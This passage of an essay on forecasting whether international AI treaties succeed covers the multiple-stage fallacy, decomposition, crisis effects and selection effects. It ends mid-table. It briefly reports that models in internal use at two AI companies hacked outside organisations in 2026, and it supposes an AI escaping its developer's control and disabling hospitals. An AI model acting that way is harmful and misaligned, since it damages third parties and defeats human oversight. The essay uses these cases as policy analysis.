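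Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to giving each stage too low a probability. The market's figure in March implied something like a 90% chance that Trump would collect the delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention. Both numbers would have sounded rash without a market to support them. One commenter replied that overconfidence is still more common than underconfidence. But the two can occur together, since a forecaster who is underconfident about every stage ends up with a total like 1.6%, which is a very confident prediction of failure.

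Finally, people overlook alternative routes and treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's case. It matters more for treaties, where detection is only a backup. A motivated sceptic has an extra reason to make all these mistakes, because each added stage makes the conclusion look more secure.

### What the defenders say

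Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of whether cryonics would work, meaning that a company would freeze people at death and someone would later revive them. Yudkowsky called the estimate absurd and egregious, and Kaufman (2016) answered each charge in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. His probabilities were already conditional, as he had explained in a footnote to the original estimate. For instance, the chance of the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had considered other routes, such as reviving the body instead of scanning the brain and simulating it, and gave bodily revival a chance below 0.1%. He had wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance how high the probability had to be for him to sign up.

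He also conceded some points. His first version had several catch-all categories for "other" failures, which added up to a 75% chance of failing for unlisted reasons, and he later cut them. He agreed that such forecasts should be taken less seriously because it is very hard to imagine three earlier successes as vividly as if they had happened.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how serious that concession is. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and the long storage would go well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. In that world, somebody would also be more likely to have developed revival technology, and the commenter thought that nine of Kaufman's ten later failure probabilities would fall. A forecaster who conditions on "society has not collapsed and the company still exists"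 misses all of this unless they ask why things went so well.

The chain rule always holds, so when the answer is wrong, the forecaster has either supplied bad probabilities or treated an optional stage as required. A critic should be able to identify the faulty number or stage, and the name "fallacy" is unhelpful here because it doesn't specify which is wrong. Yudkowsky didn't identify either in Kaufman's estimate, and several commenters complained that he had used the label in place of an argument. One of them relayed a former participant's recollection that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, broke questions into stages all the time.

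Kaufman's counterexample is the conversion funnel, in which a company predicts sales by estimating how many people will see an advertisement, how many of those will click on it and how many of those will pay. Kaufman says these estimates do much better than guessing the final rate directly. The comparison is fair, but a company learns its conditional probabilities by counting thousands of customers at every step, and AI treaties have no such record.

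A stronger version of the criticism holds that even forecasters who condition on every earlier stage will give probabilities that are too low, because the same habits of thought shape every estimate. A forecaster who believes that governments never act against commercial interests will give low figures for adoption, inspection and enforcement. If governments then ratify a costly treaty, that is evidence against the belief, yet it's easy to accept the ratification and still apply the belief to the next stage. The problem is worse when the forecaster is responding to someone more optimistic, as is often the case. Each stage that succeeds as the optimist expected is a reason to trust the optimist about the next one, even if the forecaster can't follow the optimist's reasoning.

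Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI provides a little data on this. The report splits its argument into a chain of premises, and several reviewers gave their own probabilities for each. Reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to do the same for others. This is very weak evidence. The sample is tiny, and computing the correlations requires leaving out one reviewer and rearranging another's answers to fit the list of premises. The correlations all come from the same few people, so counting how many are positive overstates the evidence. They also show only that reviewers' opinions vary together, which would be true even if one reviewer had every conditional probability right.

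The pattern still matters to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. Multiplying the average answers for each step would leave out the covariance between the answers and probably give too low an overall probability, as with the survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*.

### People also overestimate conjunctions

Psychologists have repeatedly found the opposite error. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and one on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they judged the series by the probability of its parts. They therefore overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

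Fischhoff (1985) tested this in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*. Respondents saw three spinners, each with a black sector, and estimated the chance that all three arrows would stop in the black. The true answer was 12.5%, 1.6% or 0.2%. Some respondents imagined playing for $100, and others imagined that the spinners stood for a leak from a waste site, exposure to the chemicals and illness. Fewer than half consistently gave the combination a probability no higher than that of its least likely part, which is the upper Fréchet bound from the previous section. As a group, respondents greatly overestimated the combined probability. Even those who respected the bound tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities.

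Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, attributed this kind of error to anchoring, in which people start from one number and adjust it too little. They thought it especially important in planning, because a plan usually succeeds only if every step does, and that can be unlikely even when each step is likely. Fischhoff mentions another possible cause, the persuasiveness of a coherent story. This is a risk for anyone who judges a treaty's chances by picturing how it would happen. A summit, a signing ceremony and inspectors arriving at a data centre make a convincing sequence, because each scene makes the next seem natural.

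These experiments justify multiplying the probabilities of the stages, but they don't show that people estimate those probabilities accurately. Fischhoff's respondents could see the size of every black sector, and the spinners were independent of one another. A treaty forecaster has to estimate the probability of each stage, and the outcome of one stage may change the probability of the next. The same person could be too optimistic when judging a treaty as a whole and too pessimistic when judging it stage by stage.

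Forecasters who consult AI models may avoid the crudest form of the error, which is to rate a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts. *OptimismBench*, a set of tests from July 2026, checked five models for this. On the English items, three of them, including Claude Opus 4.6, never made the error, while the other two made it 5% and 10% of the time. All five did much worse on items about whether a probability moves steadily in the right direction as its cause gets stronger, with reversals in 28% to 33% of cases. A model that passes the first test can still give poor conditional probabilities.

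### Does splitting a question improve the forecast?

An experiment could settle much of this argument by comparing the accuracy of people who multiply stages with that of people who answer directly. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for such tests on yes-or-no events and found almost nothing. The studies it cites mostly concern other tasks, such as separating a sales series into a trend and a seasonal pattern. It also quotes a 2006 survey of forecasting research, which says that splitting a judgement can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra questions tire people out. The review suggests that four forecasters could run a trial of about 70 questions in less than six hours.

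The best older evidence is about quantities. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate ten figures, either directly or by multiplying components. Decomposition helped with five of the six very large numbers. Direct estimates of annual car accidents in the United States were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and decomposed estimates by a factor of less than 2. For the smaller numbers, decomposition usually made estimates worse. It increased the typical error for annual immigration from Argentina from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47.

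MacGregor and Armstrong expected decomposition to work when people know more about the parts than about the whole and when their errors in the parts are not strongly correlated. If two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. MacGregor's later guidance, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, repeats that multiplying is especially sensitive to such errors. Treaty forecasts don't meet these conditions well. A probability between 2% and 15% is easier to grasp than billions of bushels of wheat, and general cynicism or optimism about governments can push the estimates for every step in the same direction.

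A newer test looks more encouraging but measures something different. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave an AI forecaster 500 questions about events in late 2025, with and without forecasts on three to five related subquestions. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The score was 0.141 without the subquestions and 0.132 with them. When the researchers resampled the questions, the version with subquestions scored better 94% of the time.

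However, the system read the subquestion forecasts as background and then made a fresh judgement about the whole question, rather than multiplying them. It also used additional research, some of it done two days later, so the improvement may come more from the extra information than from splitting the question. If the result applies to treaties at all, it favours using the links to inform a direct estimate.

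Bosse and colleagues also noticed that when a large institution announced an intention, questions about whether it would follow through within about three months almost always resolved "no". Governments work slowly, which treaty forecasters should remember when a summit produces a promising communiqué. The multiple-stage fallacy is a reason to distrust low overall probabilities calculated from long lists of steps, but it doesn't justify a high probability for a step that usually fails.

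### ControlAI's estimate for a ban on superintelligence

ControlAI, the advocacy group that Miotti leads, published a forecast in 2026 that raises all of these problems at once. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, estimate that the group would have about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban on superintelligence with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. A footnote says that the figures come mostly from gut feeling. It then lists six barriers that the authors considered:

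1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing extremely fast.
2. Its cautious estimates of what money can buy, such as advertising views per dollar, hold up.
3. The approach proves itself at around $50 million a year, and the group can go on raising that much if a ban takes longer than a year.
4. The issue becomes one of the ten most prominent in the United States and in two or three other major countries.
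5. The governments that champion a ban understand the danger well enough to act effectively, and public debate doesn't become distracted or confused.
6. Major powers, including the United States and China, conclude that a ban serves their interests and try to enforce it globally. Alternatively, if China or others stay out, the coalition is strong enough to deter them from building superintelligence.

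The last item includes a second route, so the authors avoided at least one of Yudkowsky's complaints. One author later said they had started by giving each barrier a probability conditional on passing the earlier ones, but worried that a long enough list can make the total as low as one likes, and so used intuition instead. Thinking about the barriers still made this author's final figure a little lower than it would have been otherwise. Another author had separately arrived at similar numbers.

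One critic asked why the larger budget would give a 30% chance rather than 3% or 0.3%, since the post contained no argument for the number. Another thought a group that opens a funding appeal with a forecast should show a record of accurate forecasts. Defenders answered that people often use rough probabilities to express how confident they are, and the author argued that any model of something as chaotic as public opinion ultimately relies on guesses.

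The author's worry about long lists was reasonable, and so was the small downward correction, which the conjunction experiments support. But dropping the product of the stage probabilities also removed the numbers that a critic could have disputed. The agreement between two authors adds little evidence, because colleagues who run the same campaign probably share assumptions about it.

The footnote lets a reader recover some of what is missing. If all six barriers were equally hard, each would need a conditional probability of about 68% to give 10% overall, or about 82% to give 30%. A reader who puts every barrier at 50%, as Silver did, gets 1.6%.

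Suppose that money helps only with the first four barriers and has no effect on the last two. The chance of passing the first four can't exceed 100%, so a 30% total on the $500 million budget means that the chance of passing the last two, given the first four, must be at least 30%. If ControlAI had a 60% chance (an invented figure) of passing the first four with $500 million, the last two would need a 50% chance, and the group's chance of passing the first four with $50 million would be 20%. A critic can then ask whether, once the issue is prominent in a few countries, there is really a 50% chance that governments design the ban well and that either the United States and China join or a coalition holds without China. Money might also improve the odds on the last two barriers, for example by paying for policy research, and the first barrier might get harder as the budget grows. Either possibility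 would change the numbers, but the two sides could then argue about a specific assumption.

The complaint that Miotti and colleagues give no reasoning is therefore fair about the late barriers but too harsh about the early ones. The group deliberately runs its campaign like a sales funnel, and it has the kind of records that make Kaufman's funnels work. About half of the British lawmakers it briefed went on to support its campaign, and about 2% of its email subscribers act on a typical request to contact their representatives. The group can use such rates to predict what a larger staff would achieve, but they are not much use for predicting whether China would accept a ban, because that step has no record of past attempts.

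The forecast is also closer to an estimate of adoption than of the whole chain. It covers whether governments would agree to a ban and try to enforce it, but not whether they would catch a secret project in time. Comparing it with the 2.5% from the opening example would make ControlAI look four times as optimistic, even though the two figures describe different events.

### A procedure for treaty forecasts

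The evidence doesn't favour either method strongly enough to justify dropping the other, so a forecaster can use both and recheck the estimates when they differ.

The conditional probabilities deserve the most time. Before estimating compliance, the forecaster should imagine reading that the United States and China have both ratified a cap on training compute, and write down several possible reasons why. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that there is a 50% chance they ratified out of real fear of the technology, a 30% chance they ratified as part of a trade bargain, and a 20% chance both regard the treaty as symbolic. If the chances of compliance in these cases are 80%, 50% and 20%, the probability of compliance given ratification is 59%. A higher chance that the treaty is symbolic would lower that figure. Someone who had asked only whether "states would comply" might have said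 50%.

A simple inequality indicates how much revision a surprise can justify. With A for adoption and H for any circumstance that might explain it:

P(H given A) ≤ P(H) ÷ P(A)

This holds because H and A together can't be more likely than H alone. Suppose H is a political shift that has a 10% chance today. If adoption has a 20% chance, the shift can be present in at most half of the futures where the treaty is adopted. If adoption has only a 5% chance, the shift could be present in all of them. The less likely a forecaster thinks adoption is, the more those futures may differ from the present, and the less reliable today's impressions of governments are as a guide to compliance.

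The forecaster should also estimate the chance of the whole outcome directly, preferably before multiplying the steps, so that the product can't anchor the estimate. The direct question must describe the same event as the chain, including any backup links. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses a formal version of this check on AI models. It applies the chain rule to a model's forecasts for three events, compares the result with the model's direct forecast that all three will happen, and tests whether the gap is larger than random noise would explain.

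A gap between the chained estimate and the direct estimate doesn't show which is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) discusses a pair of election forecasts, 40% and 50%, that can't both be right, and warns against simply replacing one with the other, since each may reflect a different perspective on the question. For a treaty, it helps to work backwards from the direct estimate. Suppose the chain gives 2.5%, the direct estimate is 12%, and adoption stays at 20%. If all four links are required, the other three would have to average about 84% to match the direct estimate. A forecaster who still finds that believable after imagining the treaty in force should raise the probabilities of those links, but if it seems absurd, the direct estimate should come down, since it may rely too heavily on a vivid story.

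A forecaster can also check an estimate by merging or splitting the links, because the total shouldn't depend on how finely the question is divided. Someone who gives compliance and effectiveness 50% each has implied a 25% chance that both hold in a treaty future, but might say 40% if asked about the two together. An adoption estimate of 20% could be split into "the United States ratifies" and "China ratifies, given that the United States has". Estimates of 40% and 50% preserve the total, but 40% and 30% reduce it to 12% without any new information. Kaufman gives a similar example, in which a person puts the chance of war at 50% and then also gives 50% each to war with Russia and war with China. The three answers are consistent only if war with one would always mean war with the other.

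If different divisions give very different totals, the forecaster should keep the one whose parts are easiest to judge from evidence. They should also choose links whose outcomes would change the overall estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute built "conditional trees" to find such links, asking forecasters how much the answer to an intermediate question would alter their view of a distant one. In a small trial, eight experienced forecasters considered whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The conditional-tree questions due to resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. A treaty forecaster might find by the same method that China's willingness to admit inspectors deserves its own link but the length of the ratification debate does not.

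The last task is to list other routes to the outcome. A coalition might restrain China without China's signature, as ControlAI's final barrier allows. Two governments might observe a limit that neither ever ratifies. Each route should count only in the futures where the main one fails, or the forecaster will count the same successes twice. Long lists are risky here too, because reluctance to give extreme probabilities now pushes the total up. Ten independent routes, each given a cautious-sounding 5%, would have a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, even if most of them deserved 0.1%, the probability Kaufman gave to reviving a frozen body.

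Some of these routes, such as an unratified understanding or strict national laws, don't involve the treaty and could reduce the danger even if negotiations collapse. They belong in a forecast of whether the danger will fall, but somebody deciding whether to pay for treaty negotiations should leave them out when estimating the treaty's chance of success.

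## Crises and shared alarm: when every link rises together

The earlier two-scenario model assumed that a serious AI crisis would make every link more likely to hold. That assumption makes a separate claim about each link, and any of these claims could be wrong.

Suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control and disables hospitals in several countries. The claim is that adoption becomes more likely because frightened governments accept restrictions they would otherwise refuse. Voters want action, AI companies lose some of their influence over legislators, and a leader who signs a cap on training can expect credit for it. Compliance becomes more likely because a government has less reason to attempt a secret training run if it believes the run could end in disaster for its own citizens. Detection becomes more likely because officials who fear what a rival is building want inspectors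 in the rival's data centres, and may open their own in exchange. The treaty can also be more effective, because negotiators who no longer have to please reluctant governments can set a low limit and close loopholes.

The alarm also has to last much longer for some links than for others. Adoption requires it only until the key states have ratified, which might take anywhere from one year to ten. Compliance has to continue for as long as the treaty is needed, which may be long after the officials who remember the crisis have retired.

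### Risk awareness moments

In forum discussions of AI safety agreements, a "risk awareness moment" is the point at which an audience, such as senior officials or the general public, becomes so worried about extreme risks from AI that very costly measures become possible, though not certain. The term is broader than "warning shot" because the worry need not come from an accident. It could also come from a speech by a respected figure or a slow build-up of evidence.

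Different audiences can become alarmed at different times, or never. American officials might be alarmed while Chinese officials are still mainly concerned with catching up. A treaty might be possible even then, since the worried country could offer the other something it wants, such as access to chips. So a forecaster who imagines that both countries have ratified should not assume that both are afraid. A country that joined to get chips has no new reason to keep the rules once it has the chips.

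Forecasters can also reason in a circle. If the only sign of a risk awareness moment is that governments start to consider extreme measures, then such moments make treaties more likely by definition. A forecaster has to identify them by other evidence, such as opinion polls, intelligence assessments or spending on safety. Even a real risk awareness moment can end without a treaty, because the two sides may fail to agree on terms, or officials may learn about the benefits of AI at the same time and decide that the risk is worth taking.

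### Three papers that assume worried governments

Several papers on AI agreements give optimistic assessments of compliance because they assume that governments are already alarmed. In *Part III* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove how the chip had been used or block forbidden uses. They also model two rival powers that have signed an agreement and could cheat on it.

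Each power gets a value of 1 if both keep to the agreement. If one cheats, the agreement collapses and they race. Winning the race is worth V, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. With r for the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w for the chance that the first state to cheat wins if it doesn't, cheating is worth V × (1 − r) × w. Keeping to the agreement is better as long as this is less than 1, or:

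w < 1 ÷ [V × (1 − r)]

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperation and that the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%. Cheating would then make sense only if a government put its chance of winning above 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. Quick detection would make such confidence hard to justify, because the rival could respond before the cheater had built up a lead.

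The more governments fear catastrophe, the more confident of winning they must be before cheating is worthwhile. The threshold is 70% if they put the risk at 5%, and 83% if they put it at 20%. If they put it above one third, cheating is never worthwhile. (The paper gives this cut-off as 1 ÷ V, or 67%, but its own inequality gives 1 − 1 ÷ V.) By the same reasoning, a leading country that expected an 80% chance of winning outside the treaty would join if it put the risk above about 17%. In this model, the same belief about risk affects both adoption and compliance, as the common-cause hypothesis requires.

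The 10% figure comes partly from a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie also exclude worlds with little concern about AI, reasoning that nobody would negotiate seriously in them. The 74% threshold therefore applies to alarmed governments, and a forecaster can use it when estimating compliance given adoption only if alarm is why the treaty exists. A president's view of the risk may also differ a good deal from researchers' survey answers.

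The threshold also depends on the values assigned to losing and winning. The model treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3 (an invented value), the threshold would fall to 68%. The threshold is even more sensitive to the value of winning, and is 56% at V = 2.

This sensitivity casts doubt on the idea that a crisis raises every link. An AI model that breaks into foreign networks is evidence that AI is dangerous, but also that it is a powerful weapon. Suppose such an incident raised governments' estimate of the risk from 10% to 20% and the value of winning from 1.5 to 2 (these numbers are also invented). The threshold would fall from 74% to 62.5%, so governments would be more tempted to cheat even though they were more afraid.

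Aarne and Petrie also describe how a major incident might affect effectiveness. If it convinced everyone that the risks were real but left their extent unclear, governments could ban all large computing jobs, then add exceptions for those known to be safe. They present this as conceivable and do not estimate how likely it is.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a treaty against superintelligence might need very little enforcement. It models the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, so a government needs only about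 11% confidence that its rival will hold back. The paper concludes that verification could be far from perfect, and that fear of the conflict a race would cause may be all the enforcement a treaty needs.

The low figure depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but each government would need to be more than 50% confident in the other.

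Katzke and Futerman assume that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They take these assumptions from people who want the United States to race, in order to show that the case for racing undermines itself. This is a fair way to criticise an argument, but it gives a forecaster no reason to think real governments fit this description.

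Their paper also gives the example of a government that understands the danger and races anyway. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. More fear of losing control would restrain this government only if it raised the first estimate above the second. Reassurance about China would work just as well if it lowered the second estimate below the first.

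In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how such an agreement should eventually loosen its limits. The answer depends on what the signatories care about, and Finke assumes they would see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s. Finke thinks states willing to negotiate limits would probably share that belief and would therefore worry less about sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. As evidence, Finke cites President Kennedy, who reportedly saw at least a one-in-three chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war, and states' later acceptance of International Atomic Energy Agency inspections that they might otherwise have found too intrusive.

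### What past crises changed

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 is a good test of Finke's assumption, because few governments have ever been so sure of a danger. Adoption did speed up. During the crisis, some urgent messages had taken hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It entered into force in October.

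The test ban treaty did not cover underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. Seismographs could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted about seven site visits a year. The Soviet Union offered two or three. Both governments were frightened, having nearly gone to war less than a year before, but they still could not agree on a number. Tests above ground could be detected from abroad, so a treaty limited to those needed no inspectors.

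The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the IAEA inspections that Finke mentions mandatory, but only for members without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had faced each other over Cuba, did not have to admit inspectors to their weapons sites.

The test ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, and its three original parties have kept their tests underground ever since. But the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after signing it than before, and their arsenals kept growing. The crisis was also not the only cause of the treaty. Negotiations on a test ban had begun in 1958, and public anger about fallout had begun even earlier.

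The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. By September, governments had adopted a convention requiring states to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and it was in force by the end of October. Drafters moved quickly partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on the subject the year before. But the convention included no reactor safety standards or inspections. A convention on reactor safety followed in 1994, and it relies on governments reviewing each other's reports.

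Chernobyl may have done more indirectly. Mikhail Gorbachev later said it changed how he thought about nuclear war, and in December 1987 he signed a treaty with the United States that eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites. The accident's effect on detection is unclear because Gorbachev had already proposed on-site inspections in January 1986, three months earlier.

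The crisis over Iraq's secret nuclear programme began with a discovery rather than a disaster. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered a large weapons programme, part of it at a complex the agency had been visiting for years. The response concentrated on detection. In 1997, the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites.

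That took six years, and each state could decide whether to sign. Most eventually did. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and twice applied it voluntarily for a time and then stopped. Detection therefore improved least in some of the places where other governments most wanted it.

In all three cases governments mainly repaired the failure that had just embarrassed them. Slow messages led to a hotline, a late warning led to a duty to warn, and a missed programme led to wider access. An AI crisis might work the same way, so a forecaster should ask which failure it would reveal. If spies found a forbidden training run by luck, governments would probably want better inspections. If a dangerous model came from a laboratory that had followed every rule, they would have more reason to tighten the rules, which would make the treaty more effective. Neither event would obviously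 raise all four links.

Covid-19 did far more harm than any of these crises, but the response was slower. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in March 2020, and its members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after the United States had left the negotiations. The members had also postponed an annex on sharing pathogens and the vaccines developed from them, and no state could sign the treaty until they agreed on it. The text states that the WHO gains no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. The size of a disaster is evidently a poor guide to how much governments will agree to.

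### Crises that led to no treaty

Looking only at crises that produced agreements would exaggerate how much crises help. In August 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would end an informal halt to nuclear testing that had lasted almost three years. In October it exploded the largest bomb ever tested. Kennedy and Khrushchev were in power then, and they were still in power when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the test ban in 1963, so even knowing who the leaders are isn't enough to predict which way a crisis will push them.

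The anthrax attacks of 2001 count more heavily against the hypothesis, because a nearly finished text already existed. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and negotiators had spent years drafting one. The United States rejected their draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of its companies and defence programmes. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. In December, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. The attacks had made the government more afraid of biological weapons, but had also made its own defence research seem more valuable.

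India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, moved hundreds of thousands of troops to their border in 2001–02. In the following years they agreed on a hotline between senior diplomats and on advance notice of missile tests, but they did not limit their weapons.

A few selected cases can't show how often crises lead to treaties, but they suggest that governments agree most easily to warn and talk to each other, which requires them to give up little. Crises may therefore raise the chance of some kind of agreement far more than the chance of a cap on AI training verified by inspectors.

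### How a crisis can lower the odds

A frightened government may decide to arm itself. After the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin put the Soviet bomb programme on an emergency footing within two weeks. In 1946, the United States proposed placing atomic energy under international control, but the plan failed, largely because the two sides disagreed about inspections and which of them would give up its advantage first. After the Cuban crisis, the Soviet Union built up its long-range missiles and had roughly caught up with the United States by the early 1970s.

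Crises can also deepen distrust, particularly when countries disagree about who caused them. After Australia called in 2020 for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and other goods. If a damaging AI system appeared and nobody could trace it, the United States and China might each suspect the other of releasing it. Inspections would then be more necessary but harder to negotiate.

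Negotiators in a hurry tend to leave out whatever is contentious. The convention adopted after Chernobyl, for example, makes it voluntary to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. A compute limit is an obvious choice for a quick agreement on AI, but a fixed limit becomes too high as algorithms improve. Haste can therefore make a treaty more likely to be adopted but less likely to be effective once adopted.

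The fear can also fade, or a different crisis can intervene. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

If the fear fades after ratification, compliance suffers instead. Suppose the parties have a 98% chance of keeping the rules in each year of alarm and a 90% chance in each calmer year (the numbers are invented). If the alarm lasts ten years, they have an 82% chance of keeping the rules throughout. If it lasts three, their chance over the same ten years is only 45%. A forecaster who assumes that governments will keep behaving as they did when they signed will overestimate compliance. Habits and institutions can slow the decline. The test ban has outlasted the fear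 behind it by decades, though it was an easy treaty to keep because its members could continue testing underground.

These mechanisms make a large difference to the overall estimate. In the two-scenario model, where every crisis helps, the treaty has an 11.5% chance of success. If half of the crises instead ended any prospect of a treaty and nothing else changed, that chance would fall to 6.7%, below the 10% for the hypothetical alternative use of the money.

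### The 2026 incidents as a live test

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models still in internal use had hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Both companies paused training and largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards, as the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, recounts in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to slow the automation of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

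The two governments were less receptive. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He also said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). The following week, China's Foreign Ministry rejected the American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering", as Curi and Caputo reported in *Scoop* (2026).

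Katzke and Futerman's model would predict a remark like Bessent's from a government with very little confidence in its rival. If that explains the remark, evidence of Chinese restraint could change American policy. But a government that intended to race regardless of what China did could say the same thing as an excuse. The Center for American Progress recognises both possibilities. The remark alone isn't enough to tell which is true, so a forecaster should give some weight to each.

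Both governments are worried, but each sees much of the danger in the other country, and this kind of alarm strengthens the case for racing as much as the case for a treaty. The Center for American Progress thinks that Chinese leaders probably fear a model rushed out by an American company more than one from their own laboratories. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster demanded in a post that the United States first prove that any rules would bind its own companies. In November, Bessent described Chinese models used in cyberattacks as dangerous and said that an American lead was the best defence against them, AsiaOne reported. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad.

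The governments' agreements so far resemble the 1963 hotline and the 1986 notification convention. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel agreed in September. Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the two sides would also share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods might eventually help inspectors, but they don't give anyone access to a data centre.

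Wider efforts are similar. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to alert one another to serious incidents and to allow outside testing in some circumstances, but set no deadlines or common limit on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. The UN Secretary-General's call later that month for a global framework doesn't bind any government either. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

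Even these modest steps may owe less to the July incidents than their timing suggests. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), Kelly, Beall and Elmgren describe discussing the loss of control over AI with Chinese researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing in April. AI was already on the agenda for the presidents' summit in May, and the US government ordered a voluntary framework for overseeing frontier models on 2 June, a month before the disclosures. The incidents probably added urgency to a conversation that had already begun. By mid-September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the two leaders' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

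It is too early to conclude that the alarm has failed. The convention after Chernobyl took five months, but the Additional Protocol took six years. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster thought in July that there was a 50% chance the incidents would lead to serious negotiations over limits on training. Suppose also that there was a 40% chance of seeing such negotiations by December if the incidents were going to lead to them, and a 5% chance otherwise. Seeing none by then should lower the 50% to about 39%, a noticeable but not decisive change.

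The incidents also did far less harm than Chernobyl or Covid-19, so they are weak evidence of how governments would respond to an AI disaster that killed people. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they define which incidents each side must report, that would improve detection slightly. An offer by either government to let the other's experts examine a laboratory after an incident would be much stronger evidence that alarm can make the harder links more likely to hold.

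## Which states join, and what their compliance shows

A government's offer to admit foreign experts would be strong evidence that it isn't hiding a forbidden training run, because a government that was hiding one would have more to lose by making the offer. The same reasoning applies to a treaty. If membership means letting inspectors into data centres, the states that join may be those that least wanted to cheat. They will then have a good record of compliance, but much of that compliance might have happened without the treaty. Political scientists call this a selection effect.

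When the states that join a treaty are those already inclined to comply, the probability of compliance given adoption is higher, so a forecaster who uses an average for all states will underestimate it. This selection can also shrink the treaty effect, which is the difference between what states do under the treaty and what the same states would have done without it.

### Restrained and tempted states

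Imagine 100 states. Forty are restrained, meaning that they have little wish to build what the treaty forbids, and sixty are tempted. Restrained states join at a rate of 80% and tempted states at 20%. After joining, 95% of the restrained states comply and 50% of the tempted ones do. Without the treaty, 90% of restrained states and 20% of tempted states would have held back anyway. (All of these numbers are invented.)

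| Number of states | Restrained | Tempted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
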